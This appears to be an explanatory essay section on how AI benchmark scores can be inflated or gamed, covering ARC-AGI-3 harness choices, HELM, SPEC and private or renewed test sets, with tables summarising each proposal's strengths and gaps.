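ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes information between a model and the game. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the hidden games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that this surprised the company because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI tripled the model's score by letting it keep its earlier reasoning and shorten its record of a long game.

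ARC Prize now reports results with two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves.

| | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 by 11 points with the standard harness and trails it by two with the adapter. The adapter's features are useful for any long task, so the higher scores with it are probably a better guide to what these models can do. The standard harness gives every model the same conditions, but those conditions, like GPT-3's prompts, don't suit every model equally well.

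ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000 with the standard harness and 99.9% for $19,000 with the adapter. The model also used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, so it had surpassed people on the benchmark's own measure of efficiency within six months of the benchmark's launch.

### How developers can prepare for new puzzles

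Each ARC puzzle is different, but developers can still practice for the format. According to the launch paper, a developer can ask a model to invent puzzles and solve them, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, little in the real test will be new to the model. The ARC Prize team believes this has happened with the first two versions of the test, perhaps unintentionally. It points out that Gemini 3 correctly matched the numbers in a puzzle to ARC's colors, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colors. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material in training, but it may have seen only the public puzzles, and the example doesn't show how much that raised its score.

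Developers can also build their own ideas about the games into the harness. The launch paper describes testing Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness that researchers designed after studying three public games. The harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Its strategies helped with some games but didn't make the model better at new games in general.

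Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a score of about 99% on public games in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, without changing any model's weights. Their harness has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. If a game scored below 80, they reran it with another model or setting and kept the better result. This raises the average even if the second model or setting is no better than the first. Because the score is their own figure and comes from public games, it is much weaker evidence than a score on hidden ones.

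Purpose-built systems can score well on hidden puzzles, as in the 2026 contest. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 part with 91.25%, and that a model with only 76 million parameters scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That model is smaller than the smallest version of GPT-3 but beat the previous year's winning score, so a system can evidently do fairly well on these puzzles without much general ability. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. Frieder credits many separate design and training choices, which is how successful hill-climbing usually works.

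### Many measures at once

A single score can hide a model's weaknesses. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tried to reveal them in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), which tested models on 16 core scenarios, such as judging film reviews or answering questions about a passage. It used seven measures: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. For example, a model might see a film review both in its original form and with typing errors. If it judges only the original correctly, its accuracy score rises but its robustness score falls. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% sure.

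Before HELM, the average model in the study had been tested on only about 18% of the core scenarios. Liang and colleagues tested 30 models under similar conditions and raised this to 96%. In 2025, the Stanford group behind HELM introduced HELM Capabilities, a smaller leaderboard that ranks models by their average score on five scenarios. It is easier to read and cheaper to run, but it again reduces each model's results to a single number.

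A developer can train toward HELM's public scenarios, just as it can with any other benchmark. It can also advertise only the measure on which its model does best, and testing more scenarios and metrics gives it more results to choose from.

Computer makers had a similar problem in the 1980s, when they advertised their machines with whichever speed tests suited them. In 1988, several competitors founded SPEC, an organization that sets shared tests for processors. The tests are real programs, such as a compiler that translates a large amount of C code. A machine's score on each program is the time taken by a reference machine divided by its own time. The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios:

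overall score = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

SPEC's computer benchmark combines results with a geometric mean, so one exceptional result counts for less, though it still helps. If a machine is twice as fast as the reference on three programs and 16 times as fast on a fourth, its ordinary average is 5.5 but its geometric mean is only about 3.4. Computer makers soon found that one program in the first suite spent nearly all its time multiplying matrices, and they improved their compilers until it ran several times faster. SPEC dropped that program in 1992 and had replaced the whole suite five times by 2017. It also separates results that use common compiler settings from results that allow special settings for each program, as one might separate GPT-3's scores from those of models fine-tuned for each task.

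*Benchmarking: Past, Present and Future* (Church, Liberman and Kordoni, 2021) uses SPEC as an example of leadership from the top and contrasts it with recent AI benchmarks, which mostly grow from the bottom up. SPEC's history supports this view, because preventing gaming took both many test programs and an organization that rival companies accepted and that could retire a bad test. AI developers have no equivalent organization and still choose for themselves which benchmarks to highlight.

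### Private and renewed test sets

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. ARC Prize uses half of the hidden games to test commercial models and saves the rest for its contest. It counts only results on hidden tests as verified. Keeping tests hidden makes it much harder for a model to memorize the answers, as ERNIE apparently did with HumanEval.

The games are harder to keep secret when ARC Prize tests commercial models, because these models run on their developers' computers and ARC Prize has to send the games there. ARC Prize requires the developers to agree not to keep the data, but the launch paper acknowledges a small risk of leaks.

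Hiding a test's questions also makes it hard for outsiders to check them. FutureHouse could report likely errors in Humanity's Last Exam because it could read the questions. For ARC-AGI-3's hidden games, outsiders have to trust ARC Prize's quality control. As part of that, ARC Prize has ten people try each game and rejects it unless at least two finish every level. Comparing public and hidden scores doesn't help much. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, but ARC Prize deliberately made the hidden games harder, so the gap isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the public ones.

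A developer can even tune its system to questions it never sees, as long as it sees its scores. In the 2026 contest, 8,466 teams made 98,208 submissions, or about 12 each. If a team submits 12 equally good versions of its system, and chance moves each score up or down by about two points, the best of the 12 will typically score about three points above the system's true level. The contest removes this advantage by ranking the final entries on a separate hidden set.

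ARC Prize also replaces its tests. The first version lasted more than five years before the second appeared, and the third followed a year later. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans a fourth for early 2027, which will test whether models can invent new ideas. Frequent replacement gives developers less time to prepare, but comparing scores across versions can't show how much a model has improved. Replacing tests often also costs more, since ARC Prize had to set up its own game studio and a testing center to make the third version.

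| Proposal | Fault it addresses | Fault it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast sets | Models exploit a dataset's usual wording | Experts miss shortcuts they haven't thought of |
| ANLI and Dynabench | Questions are too easy for current models | Old questions don't target a new model's weaknesses |
| Generalization leaderboard and BabyLM | Developers gain points by adding training text | Extra compute can still raise scores |
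| ARC-AGI | Models have practiced the tasks | Developers can generate similar puzzles or design a special harness |
| HELM | One score hides many weaknesses | Developers can advertise their best measure |
| SPEC | Rivals each choose their own tests | Makers can tune for a program until SPEC retires it |
| Private test sets | Models memorize test questions | Outsiders can't check the questions |
| Renewed test sets | Developers have years to prepare | Old and new scores aren't comparable |
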